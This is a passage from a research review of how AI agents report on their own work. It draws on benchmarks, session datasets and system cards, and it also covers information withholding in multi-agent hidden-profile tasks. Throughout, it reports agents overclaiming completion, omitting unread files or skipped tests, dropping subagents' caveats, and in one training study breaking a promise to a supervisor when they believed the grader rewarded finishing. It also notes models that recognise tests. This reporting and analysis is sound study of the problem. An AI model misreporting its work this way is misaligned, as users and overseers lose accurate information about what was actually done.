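| AppWorld, two agent designs (Advani) | 1,425 | 589 | 71% |
| Building agents (Wang and colleagues) | 9 | 31 | At least 23% |

The "at most" entries assume that every agent that finished its work said so. Nothing in the builders' records contradicted the 31 other claims in the last row, but some may still be false.

The customer-service agents disguised more than a third of their failures, but most of their success claims were true because they completed 82% of their tasks. The OverclaimBench agents touched every file in only 32% of runs, so a claim to have read every file was more likely false than true. A supervising agent should therefore trust the same worker less on long and tedious jobs than on routine ones.

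The AppWorld row covers two of the four agent designs in the collection, all of which used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out the other two because their agents never recorded a failure in 4,680 runs. Those agents wrote "success" whenever they reached the end of a task, and otherwise wrote nothing. A supervising agent that relied on these entries could tell that a worker had stopped, but not whether it had succeeded.

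These calculations cover reports to users and scoring software, not to supervising agents. A worker might admit more to a supervising agent that can reassign the unfinished part, or less to one that has asked for a short summary. OverclaimBench comes close to testing this, because some of its agents delegated reading to subagents, but it scored only the main agent's final report. When that report didn't mention an unread file, we can't tell from the scores whether a subagent had failed to mention the file or the main agent had dropped the warning.

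## How often do reports in everyday use hide gaps?

Agents may hide gaps less often in everyday use than in the tests described so far. Smyth and colleagues designed their file reviews to elicit false claims, and Guo and colleagues broke something in every task they set. Everyday tasks are often shorter, and agents can usually complete them.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming work and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a statement about the work that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The agents wrote these reports for human developers, so the figure isn't direct evidence of what a worker agent tells a supervising agent.

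### A random sample of reports

The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The developers had switched on a tool that saves each session next to their code in a public repository (*SWE-chat*, 2026). These volunteers are probably keener on new tools than most developers. The collection contains no private company code, and it may also be missing sessions that developers abandoned.

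Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random and looked for one report in each. They dropped 65 sessions that had no suitable report or whose report wasn't clearly within the study's scope. One researcher compared each remaining report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second researcher checked the results. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left a claim undecided if the records didn't show whether it was faithful.

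Most individual claims were sound. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on these claims, and its published scores imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims tested (21%) were unfaithful. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had at least two and 57 had at least three.

Some of these claims hid no gap. For example, an agent that miscounts the items it has finished has made an error about work it did. But the 37% figure leaves out omissions. Yang and colleagues assessed the statements in each report, so a report that didn't mention a skipped test could still pass as faithful if everything it did mention was true. In OverclaimBench, omissions made up about a third of the misleading reports (213 of 622), so the 37% could leave out many gaps.

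Yang and colleagues warn against treating 37% as an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. They took only one report per session, so each report from a long session was less likely to be selected. Some of the undecided claims may also be false.

### When users object

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give a lower figure, 22.58%, but as a share of complaints, not of reports. They had a language model search 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. A second pass discarded poorly supported episodes, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

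Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve more than one problem.

In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. In the next message, the developer reported a database error caused by a missing column.

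Tang and colleagues counted this episode because the developer ran into the error and said so. Their figure leaves out accurate reports and false ones that nobody challenged. In an invented example, agents write 1,000 reports, and 370 of them contain a false claim. Developers object to 100 of these and make 340 other complaints, so inaccurate reporting accounts for 23% of complaints (100 of 440). If the developers had noticed only 50 of the false reports, the share would fall to 13% (50 of 390), even though the agents were no more honest.

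Tang and colleagues' data are weak evidence that false reports are becoming more common. Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell. The share could have grown because agents improved faster at other things. The increase also isn't statistically significant in separate analyses of code editors and command-line tools.

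Agents rarely corrected themselves in these sessions. Tang and colleagues could see a correction in 1,504 episodes of all kinds, and the agent made about 45 of those corrections without prompting. However, they recorded a problem only if the developer objected to it, so they would have missed most cases in which an agent corrected itself first.

They also merged subagents' output into the main agent's messages, so their counts can't show what subagents told the main agent. But SWE-chat keeps the subagents' transcripts where the software allows it. Researchers could measure disclosure between agents in real work by comparing those transcripts with what the subagents reported to the main agent. Yang and colleagues propose the same question about subagents' summaries for future research.

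### What the agents got wrong

In Yang and colleagues' database repair case, described earlier, the developer restarted the server after the agent's assurance and got the same missing-table errors. The agent re-examined its code and found the bug only after the developer challenged it.

The agent could evidently find the bug by rereading the code, but it claimed success without rereading it. It could also have reported that it hadn't yet restarted the server. The developer found the problem by trying to use the program, which a supervising agent might not do before assigning the next task.

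To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues collected more cases like this one. They started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the fault. This gave 395 claims, of which they could classify 339.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
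|---|---|---|
| Overstated success: a required part was missing | 110 | The agent said all changes to a form were in place, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Overstated success: the program didn't work under a promised condition | 71 | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the search page still asked for 100 results |
| Overstated success: a partial step or check stood in for proof | 56 | The agent said a plugin should start normally after testing it with a simulated client, but it hung when the user tried it |
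| Misreported observations | 45 | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder contained 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | The agent said a tool never prints a certain message in test mode, but the user had a test run that printed it |
| Evidence from the wrong place or version | 28 | The agent called a new release healthy, but the health check was for the previous one |

Some claims appear in more than one row. Counted once each, 235 of the 339 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work.

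Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. A supervising agent could have rerun the tests without discovering this.

Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 339 claims concealed a known gap. The most likely ones are probably the 56 that relied on a partial step or check, because the transcript shows what the agent did and didn't test. In the plugin case, the transcript contained a test with a simulated client but none with the real program, and the agent could have reported that. The search-limit case looks more like an error the agent hadn't noticed.

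One of the faulty explanations involved delegation. The main agent was investigating why an app played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report to the user, the main agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream without audio, which none of the tests had established. The doubt had reached the main agent, which left it out. This is only one case, but it comes from real work rather than material that researchers prepared.

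We can't tell from these 339 claims how often agents confess when challenged, because Yang and colleagues selected only cases in which the agent confessed. Comparing the number of selected cases with the original 1,221 passages wouldn't give a confession rate either, since they also excluded cases for other reasons, such as missing source material.

The selection probably affects the proportions in the table too. A user who tries a broken feature will notice straight away that the agent overstated its success, but few users will count the items in a list of pending tasks. The random sample of 435 reports doesn't depend on users noticing problems, which is why the 37% comes from it.

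### The cost of putting it right

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the false claim in 286 of the selected cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes.

The recorded time excludes the gaps between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so it doesn't measure how long the user spent reading or testing. It includes time spent finishing or repairing the work, which would often have been necessary after an honest report too. The false claim itself could therefore have added more or less than 12.71 minutes.

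Yang and colleagues also classed 40% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other SWE-chat sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software rather than the report.

### Failures that nobody noticed for weeks

In all of these repair cases, a user noticed the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) looks at how long problems can last before a user notices them. Wu runs a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information, summarise it with language models and send the results through messaging apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal.

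The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output eventually noticed about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a failure they caught immediately wouldn't have counted as silent.

Most of these incidents were faults in scripts or in how Wu had set up the system, not agents concealing gaps in their work. In one, a new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In four incidents, the system turned a failure into plausible but false content. For example, a bug put error messages into a file meant to hold notes for a language model, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that hadn't happened. In another of the four, after the language model for a weekly review failed, a script kept filling the review with leftover headings and recording that the model had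 run. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Two of the other incidents resemble what can happen between agents. An evening summary failed two days running because a backup provider's free allowance had run out. The original error message included this cause, but three layers of software each passed on less of it, and the only explanation Wu received was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a generic server error. A worker agent's caveat could disappear in the same way when it passes through several layers of supervision.

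In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings blocked both the backups to an external drive and the tools Wu was using to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A worker agent can create the same confusion by reporting "no problems found" when it couldn't open the files it was supposed to check.

Wu later added a daily job in which a language model criticises the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

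The durations and the 70% come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with help from an AI model, and no independent reviewer checked the classifications. The study leaves out failures that were still silent when it ended, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days.

### Developers' own measurements

AI companies also test how honestly their models report on work, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 4.6% of the new model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

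This is a large improvement by Anthropic's own measure, but it is hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 75% of its incomplete reviews. The difference may come from how the two evaluations are designed. Anthropic gives the model a prewritten transcript of work that isn't its own. The transcript contains failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass, so the model can see the evidence. In OverclaimBench, the agent has to report on its own work and realise that it never opened some of the files.

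According to the commentary *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same card covers 886 real sessions in which Anthropic used Mythos 5 internally, and describes six recurring kinds of failure. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort or presented guesses as facts. A list of failures doesn't give a rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.6% or with Yang and colleagues' 37%.

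Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that they were being tested. According to the company, its test results are therefore a less certain guide to what the models will do outside tests.

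Recordings of ordinary work largely avoid this problem, but they soon go out of date. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used date from January to April 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses labelled with a model, so the sessions provide little evidence about how other companies' agents report their work.

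## Does working in a team change what agents disclose?

When several agents share a job, each has less to read, so fewer files should go unread. But no single agent sees all the work, which could make the remaining gaps harder to notice and report. To measure the overall effect, Smyth and colleagues repeated their file reviews, requiring agents to use subagents in one condition and prohibiting it in the other.

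### Reviews with and without subagents

The experiment covered six of the original twelve models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the three GPT-5.6 models. The prompts for the two conditions differed in a single instruction, which told agents either to have subagents do substantial parts of the review or to do everything themselves. Each model attempted each of the five tasks 20 times per condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. Every agent told to delegate started at least one subagent, and no agent in the other condition did.

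Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects mentioned in the final reports rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Claude Opus 5 did best, mentioning 69.7% of defects when it worked alone and 95.7% when it used subagents.

However, reports on the reviews that remained incomplete were less honest on average. The misleading share of these reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. There were also far fewer of them, as the counts below show. (The counts follow from the percentages that Smyth and colleagues give for each model.)

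| Outcome of the review | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete, with an admission | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete, with an omission | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete, with an overclaim | 207 | 98 |
| All runs | 600 | 600 |

When agents worked in teams, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Overclaims more than halved, while omissions rose slightly. Agents also almost stopped admitting gaps. Claude Fable 5 admitted the gap in 20 of its 57 incomplete reviews when it worked alone, but in none of its 22 incomplete reviews when it had subagents.

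Delegation both helped and hurt readers of these reports. When a report mentioned no gap, the review had touched every file 48% of the time without subagents (258 of 534) and 69% of the time with them (405 of 588). But when a review did have a gap, the report mentioned it 19% of the time without subagents and 6% with them.

### Did delegation make agents less candid?

The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't by itself show that working in a team changed what agents disclosed, because the two figures describe different sets of reviews. Delegation helped many agents finish, and so affected which reviews were left in the comparison.

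Delegation could have produced the observed totals of 12 admissions and 183 misleading reports without changing candour, just by helping some agents finish. They would have had to finish 54 of the 66 reviews that would otherwise have ended in an admission, and 93 of the 276 that would otherwise have ended in a misleading report. This is plausible because an agent that can tell its user which files it hasn't read can also hand those files to a subagent, while an agent that has lost track of them can't. But this doesn't explain why omissions rose from 69 to 85. Either that rise was chance, or delegation also led some agents to leave out gaps that they would otherwise have covered with a false claim.

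The same totals are also consistent with delegation making agents less candid. A main agent that receives six summaries may not notice that no agent covered a particular folder, whereas an agent working alone at least has a record of what it opened. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody knows what a particular delegated run would have reported without subagents.

Comparisons across all 600 runs avoid the problem because the researchers chose the condition for each run. In these comparisons, requiring subagents led to fewer misleading reports and fewer admissions.

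Most of the rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models, whose reports were misleading in 65% of incomplete reviews without subagents (103 of 159) and 88% with them (75 of 85). The GPT models' share could rise only slightly, from 95% without subagents to 98% with them.

Smyth and colleagues also looked at the original test, in which agents could choose whether to delegate. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 overclaimed in 56% of the incomplete reviews they did with subagents (24 of 43) and 74% of those they did without (63 of 85). This agrees with the fall in overclaims in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because the models delegated more on some tasks than on others.

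### What the subagents told the main agent

As in the original test, the researchers scored only the main agent's final report, so the experiment measured what that agent told users. A delegated review could have gone wrong at several points before the final report.

A subagent might claim to have read files it never opened, or the main agent might leave a subagent's admission of a gap out of the final report. The main agent might also forget to assign a folder to anyone, so no subagent would have a gap to report. In all three cases, the language-model judge would record an overclaim if the final report said that the team had read everything.

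Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges one of these problems in its system card for Opus 5: the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. To count the files, the researchers collected the subagents' session records. They could presumably also use those records to check what each subagent reported to the main agent, but they don't publish such a comparison.

Some main agents did explain clearly who had done what. In one review of the computing estate, Fable 5 told the user which parts it had read itself and which it had given to a subagent. It also said it had checked the subagent's main findings against the files. One of those findings was the disabled fraud alarm that Fable 5 had overlooked in the solo run described earlier. A user could tell from this report which conclusions a second agent had checked.

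### Facts that only one agent holds

Experiments on group decisions show more directly what agents tell each other. Psychologists have long used hidden-profile tasks to study human groups. In these tasks, the facts that every member knows favour the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favour the right one.

Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben, and every strength counts equally. All three agents know that Ben has relevant experience, good references and no notice period, and that Ana has a relevant degree. Each agent also knows one thing about Ana that the others don't: she led a similar project, she speaks the client's language, or she came top in the skills test. On its own, each agent would choose Ben, because it knows of three strengths for him and two for Ana. But together the agents know of four strengths for Ana, so she is the better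 choice.

Sharing one of the private facts isn't enough. If only the agent that knows about the project speaks up, the other two see a tie, and the speaker still prefers Ben because it has learned nothing new.

A worker agent that has skipped a test is in a similar position, because only it knows about the skipped test and everything else suggests that the work is finished. The comparison is limited because the agents in these tasks are equals with no supervising agent, and their private facts concern the options, not shortcomings in their own work.

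In August 2026 Anthropic published results from groups of four agents that discussed choices of this kind, including hiring, investment and property decisions, and then voted between two options. The groups held 400 discussions for each model. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the decisions themselves were easy.

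If four agents each chose between the two options by tossing a coin, at least three would pick the better one 31% of the time. On most models, the groups did little better than that or did worse, presumably because the shared facts drew them towards the wrong answer.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a larger test with 65 hidden-profile tasks in areas such as healthcare and organisational planning. Five of the tasks are adapted from experiments in which human groups had reliably failed. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), groups of agents running on 15 models from four families often reached the wrong answer even though they had enough information between them, and larger or better-reasoning models weren't reliably better at pooling what they knew.

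That last finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that performance improves with model intelligence. The HiddenBench results first appeared in 2025, before Mythos 5, which accounts for much of the improvement Anthropic reports. We don't know whether other recent models would perform as well.

Human groups have the same difficulty. *Consilience* cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 analysis of many hidden-profile studies. They found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. The groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

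### Withheld facts and ignored facts

A group can fail a hidden-profile task because members never mention their private facts, or because the others hear those facts and don't act on them. Anthropic's scores don't show how often each happened. Asking workers to disclose more won't help if the supervising agent ignores what they say.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, measured disclosure separately. Before training three small open-weight models to share more, they ran each one on HiddenBench in groups of four agents. They counted how many of their own private facts the agents stated at any point in five rounds of discussion.

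| Model | Private facts stated | Correct group decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% | 33.9% |

Gemma's agents left out nine facts out of ten and made the worst decisions. But Qwen3-4B did as well as Qwen3-8B while apparently sharing about a third as much. The way disclosure was measured may explain part of this mismatch. A fact counted as stated only if at least 60% of its main words appeared in the holder's message, so a heavily paraphrased fact could be counted as unstated. The true disclosure rates may therefore be higher, and the ranking of the models is uncertain.

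Chen and colleagues also recorded when agents disclosed their private facts. Qwen3-8B agents stated 61.1% of them in their first message and had stated 68.5% by the end. If an agent left a fact out of its first message, it had about a one in five chance of stating it in its four remaining turns. A supervising agent might therefore learn little more by giving its workers extra turns without asking specific questions.

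Agents also withheld facts needed to answer the group's question, even when they had nothing to hide. In a second test, the group had to name something, such as an album, using two paragraphs held by different agents. The agents with those paragraphs stated the supporting fact 53%, 57% and 34% of the time for the three models, in the same order as above.

One HiddenBench discussion contained both kinds of failure. Four Qwen3-8B agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. The shared information favoured Central Depot, but the right choice was Hilltop Storage. The four private facts were that Bayview Warehouse had lost half its roof, flooding threatened Central Depot's foundation, Central Depot's backup generator was destroyed, and only Hilltop had a full staff.

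The agent that knew the generator was destroyed said only that a warehouse with a damaged generator would risk delays. The agent that knew about Hilltop's staff didn't share what it knew either. All four then voted for Bayview, including the agent that knew about the roof, even though its briefing contained the decisive objection to Bayview.

Chen and colleagues' counting example shows why it can matter whether agents share evidence or only conclusions. Four agents each held four words and had to work out how often "delta" appeared across all 16. One agent miscounted its own list. The agents repeated their counts to each other without showing the words, and all four settled on a total of 18, though there were only 16 words and the correct answer was five. If they had posted their lists, another agent could have caught the error. A supervising agent that receives only final messages also sees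 conclusions without the evidence needed to check them.

The legal reviews by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to supervision because workers reported to a supervising agent. Withheld and unused information were both common in these reviews.

Groups can also fail to benefit from a member who knows more than the rest, the problem *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) is named for. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in debates on medical, financial and other questions. Their software usually showed each agent the others' answers and explanations after every round, so agents could not keep their answers secret.

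In some debates, only a minority of the agents began with the correct answer. Teams of three adopted the minority's answer in 7.9% of all debates and rejected it in 11.4%. For teams of seven, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. So when only a minority began with the correct answer, the small teams adopted it about 41% of the time and the large ones 12%. The larger teams also included different models, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, an agent that reports a problem to a large group probably can't count on the group to act on it.

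Anthropic notes that making agents more receptive to a lone team member is risky, because that member can also be wrong or dishonest. In another of its tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Claude Sonnet models' share of correct decisions fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it seems possible for a model to get better at using a lone member's facts without becoming easy to deceive.

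### Why counts of withholding disagree

Several research groups have sorted recorded failures into categories, and their figures for withheld information differ greatly. One widely used set of categories is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that MAST contains 14 types of failure and is based on 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. One type is "information withholding", which *LumiMAS* (2025) explains as a failure to share critical data across agents. Ignoring another agent's input is a separate type.

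Chen and colleagues had a language model apply MAST to conversations from HiddenBench, the paragraph task and a set of mathematics problems. It found withholding in 18.5% of the conversations and ignored input in 26.3%. Pitre and colleagues, using their own categories, found "poor information sharing" in 29 of 3,211 failed debates, which made it one of their rarest labels. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists a 0.8% rate of withholding under MAST and attributes that figure to its own agents' runs.

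| Source | What the figure measures | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| *Think Locally, Explain Globally* | Apparently, share of all failure labels | 0.8% |
| Pitre and colleagues | Share of failed debates | 0.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, using MAST | Share of conversations | 18.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, counting facts | Share of private facts never stated | 31.5% to 90.1% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the rates were calculated. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the rates for the six types of failure between agents add up exactly to the group's total. This suggests that each rate is a share of all failures found, because a conversation can contain several types, and shares of conversations would normally add up to more than the total. Chen and colleagues found withholding in 18.5% of conversations, which is 23 times the 0.8% in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. But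 their conversations had an average of 3.29 types of failure each, so withholding made up about 5.6% of their labels (18.5% divided by 3.29), which is about seven times 0.8%.

The tasks also differed in how much agents could withhold. HiddenBench gives every agent a private fact and makes success depend on sharing it. In most of Pitre and colleagues' debates, the agents answered the same question and the software passed their reasoning around automatically. An agent in such a debate could be wrong or stubborn, but it had little to withhold. Pitre and colleagues also say that their collection doesn't fully cover software-development agents, shared boards or long jobs in which agents communicate through files. Their low figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a coding agent would report a skipped test.

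Other labels may also include some withholding. Pitre and colleagues labeled 300 of the failed debates (9.3%) as having evidence from a tool or document that was "ignored or not shared". A supervisor would most need to tell these two problems apart, but the label combines them, so we can't say how many of the 300 involved an agent that withheld evidence.

Even the instructions given to the model that does the sorting can change the figures. Pitre and colleagues found communication errors of all kinds in 34.6% of a sample of successful debates, but in only 18.4% of comparable failed ones. The prompt for successful debates told the model to report any errors that the record supported, so it flagged minor problems of a sort it had passed over in the failed debates. Pitre and colleagues therefore don't conclude that successful groups communicate worse.

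Whom the agents work for determines whether silence is a failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. They argue that withholding means something different when agents represent different people, since an agent negotiating for a buyer may be right not to reveal the buyer's highest price. A worker agent and its supervising agent normally serve the same user, so MAST's original view of withholding as a failure fits them better.

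Chen and colleagues' two figures suggest that judging a conversation as a whole can miss a lot of withholding. If each of four private facts has an independent 68.5% chance of being stated, all four will be stated in only 22% of discussions. So even Qwen3-8B, the most forthcoming of the three models, would leave out at least one fact in roughly 78% of its HiddenBench discussions. The judge found withholding in only 18.5% of conversations, although these included mathematics problems, where a single agent worked with a program and had no teammate to inform. After training, all three models stated more of their private facts, but the judge's figure was almost unchanged at 18.7%.

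Counting individual facts is the more useful method for supervision because a single unstated fact, such as a skipped test, can mislead a supervising agent. To use this method, researchers need to know in advance what each agent knows. They can plant the facts, as in HiddenBench, or search a worker's transcript for gaps the worker knew about.

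## Why would an agent keep quiet about a gap?

Counting unreported facts shows how often agents stay silent, but not why. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may not fix another. For example, penalties for hiding gaps can't make a worker agent report a gap it never noticed.

There are at least five possible explanations. More than one could apply to the same report, but each predicts silence under different conditions.

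| Explanation | When silence should be most common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap never registered | Nothing in the transcript draws attention to the gap | A prompt to compare the assignment with the work |
| Training rewarded apparent success | The work is hard to finish and hard to check | Graders that compare reports with transcripts |
| Deference | Others have already said that the work is fine | Asking for the worker's view before it hears theirs |
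| Admitting costs more than hiding | Reviewers rarely catch gaps, or treat admissions harshly | More checking, or cheaper admissions |
| Deliberate concealment | The agent expects that nobody will find out | Records that the agent can't alter |

Most of the evidence concerns reports to users or behaviour in training. Very little comes from live messages to a supervising agent.

### The gap never registered

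Models can fail to notice a problem even when they have the evidence. Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with the faulty proof step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model certified the proof, it had silently replaced the condition on the page with the stronger one that the standard argument uses.

In an invented example, a proof divides by x after assuming only that x isn't negative, so x could be zero. A model restating the proof could use the usual assumption instead and write "since x is positive, we can divide by it". The restated argument is valid, so it contains no gap for the model to report.

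In the same reports, the model wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, which a reader could see without any mathematics. The model seems to have described the document it expected instead of the one it had. A model could falsely claim to have read every file for a similar reason, since a typical review does cover every file. Smyth and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation, and they add that a model might also find a problem and lose track of it before writing its report.

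This would also help explain why Claude Fable 5 did much better in Anthropic's own test, where the failures were visible in the transcript, than in OverclaimBench. The tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

However, agents also fail to report some gaps that leave a clear trace. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes an agent that ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told Greenblatt that the task was done. When he found that the computers didn't work and asked about it, the agent readily explained that the script had failed.

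Greenblatt says that if he asks an agent whether it completed all of its instructions, it usually says at once that it didn't. This shows that the agent could find the gap when asked, but not that it was taking the gap into account when it wrote the report, because the model can work out from the question what to look for. A person can likewise leave something out of a summary and remember it as soon as somebody asks.

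### Training rewarded the appearance of success

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished, both earn the same reward, and making the claim takes much less effort.

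Smyth and colleagues point out that a grader may prefer a report that falsely says the work is complete over one that lists what is missing, and training would then discourage disclosure. Many training methods also give one score to the whole attempt, so a sentence such as "I read all the files" can become more likely because the work around it was good, even though no grader checked whether it was true.

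Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents tended to skip the harder parts of an assignment, especially where a failure wouldn't be obvious, and then not mention it. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, which he guesses rewarded this behaviour in training. Opus 4.5 also often declared a task finished shortly before its context window filled up, possibly because training had penalised long attempts or cut them off.

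These are one researcher's impressions, and he says the problem is probably more common in his work because his tasks are unusually difficult. But at least one developer has given a similar explanation for its own model's behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves some weight, though it isn't a controlled test.

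*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that the behaviour grew during training. A judge model scored written answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. The judge could give these answers high scores, so the researchers had to regrade them with instructions to quote supporting text for each content requirement and give no credit for the claims alone. These were written answers rather than reports on an agent's actions, but the same incentive would apply to an agent whose grader reads only its final message.

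### What a model believes about its grader

The best experimental evidence that such incentives affect honesty comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards would change how honestly it behaved. They used intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

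The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a large collection of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents in one collection said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Those in the other said the reverse. They used training rather than putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test and behaved accordingly.

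Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. It could instead keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, over about 300 runs each.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
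|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's rate by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief. But some of the drop to 9% could have another cause. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest, no matter who supposedly wanted it.

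The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or leadership. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning whatever the documents said.

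In this test, the honest choice was to admit that the work was unfinished, and whether the late version did so depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted. Breaking a promise is different from leaving a gap unreported, though, and the test's rates don't apply to released models, which do receive safety training.

### Training that never tested the difference

Training could also produce false reports without fooling any grader. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to finish its work would then have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to say its work was finished. The two would behave differently only when given a long and tedious job, such as reading 519 files.

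Researchers call this possibility goal misgeneralisation, and it needs a different remedy. A stricter grader wouldn't help, because there would be no false reports to catch on those training tasks. Developers would have to add tasks on which agents do leave work unfinished, and check what they say about it. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either account, and their results fit both.

### Deference and conformity

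An agent might also keep quiet about a gap it has noticed because someone else has already said the work is fine. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how sycophancy spreads through a group of six small open-weight models.

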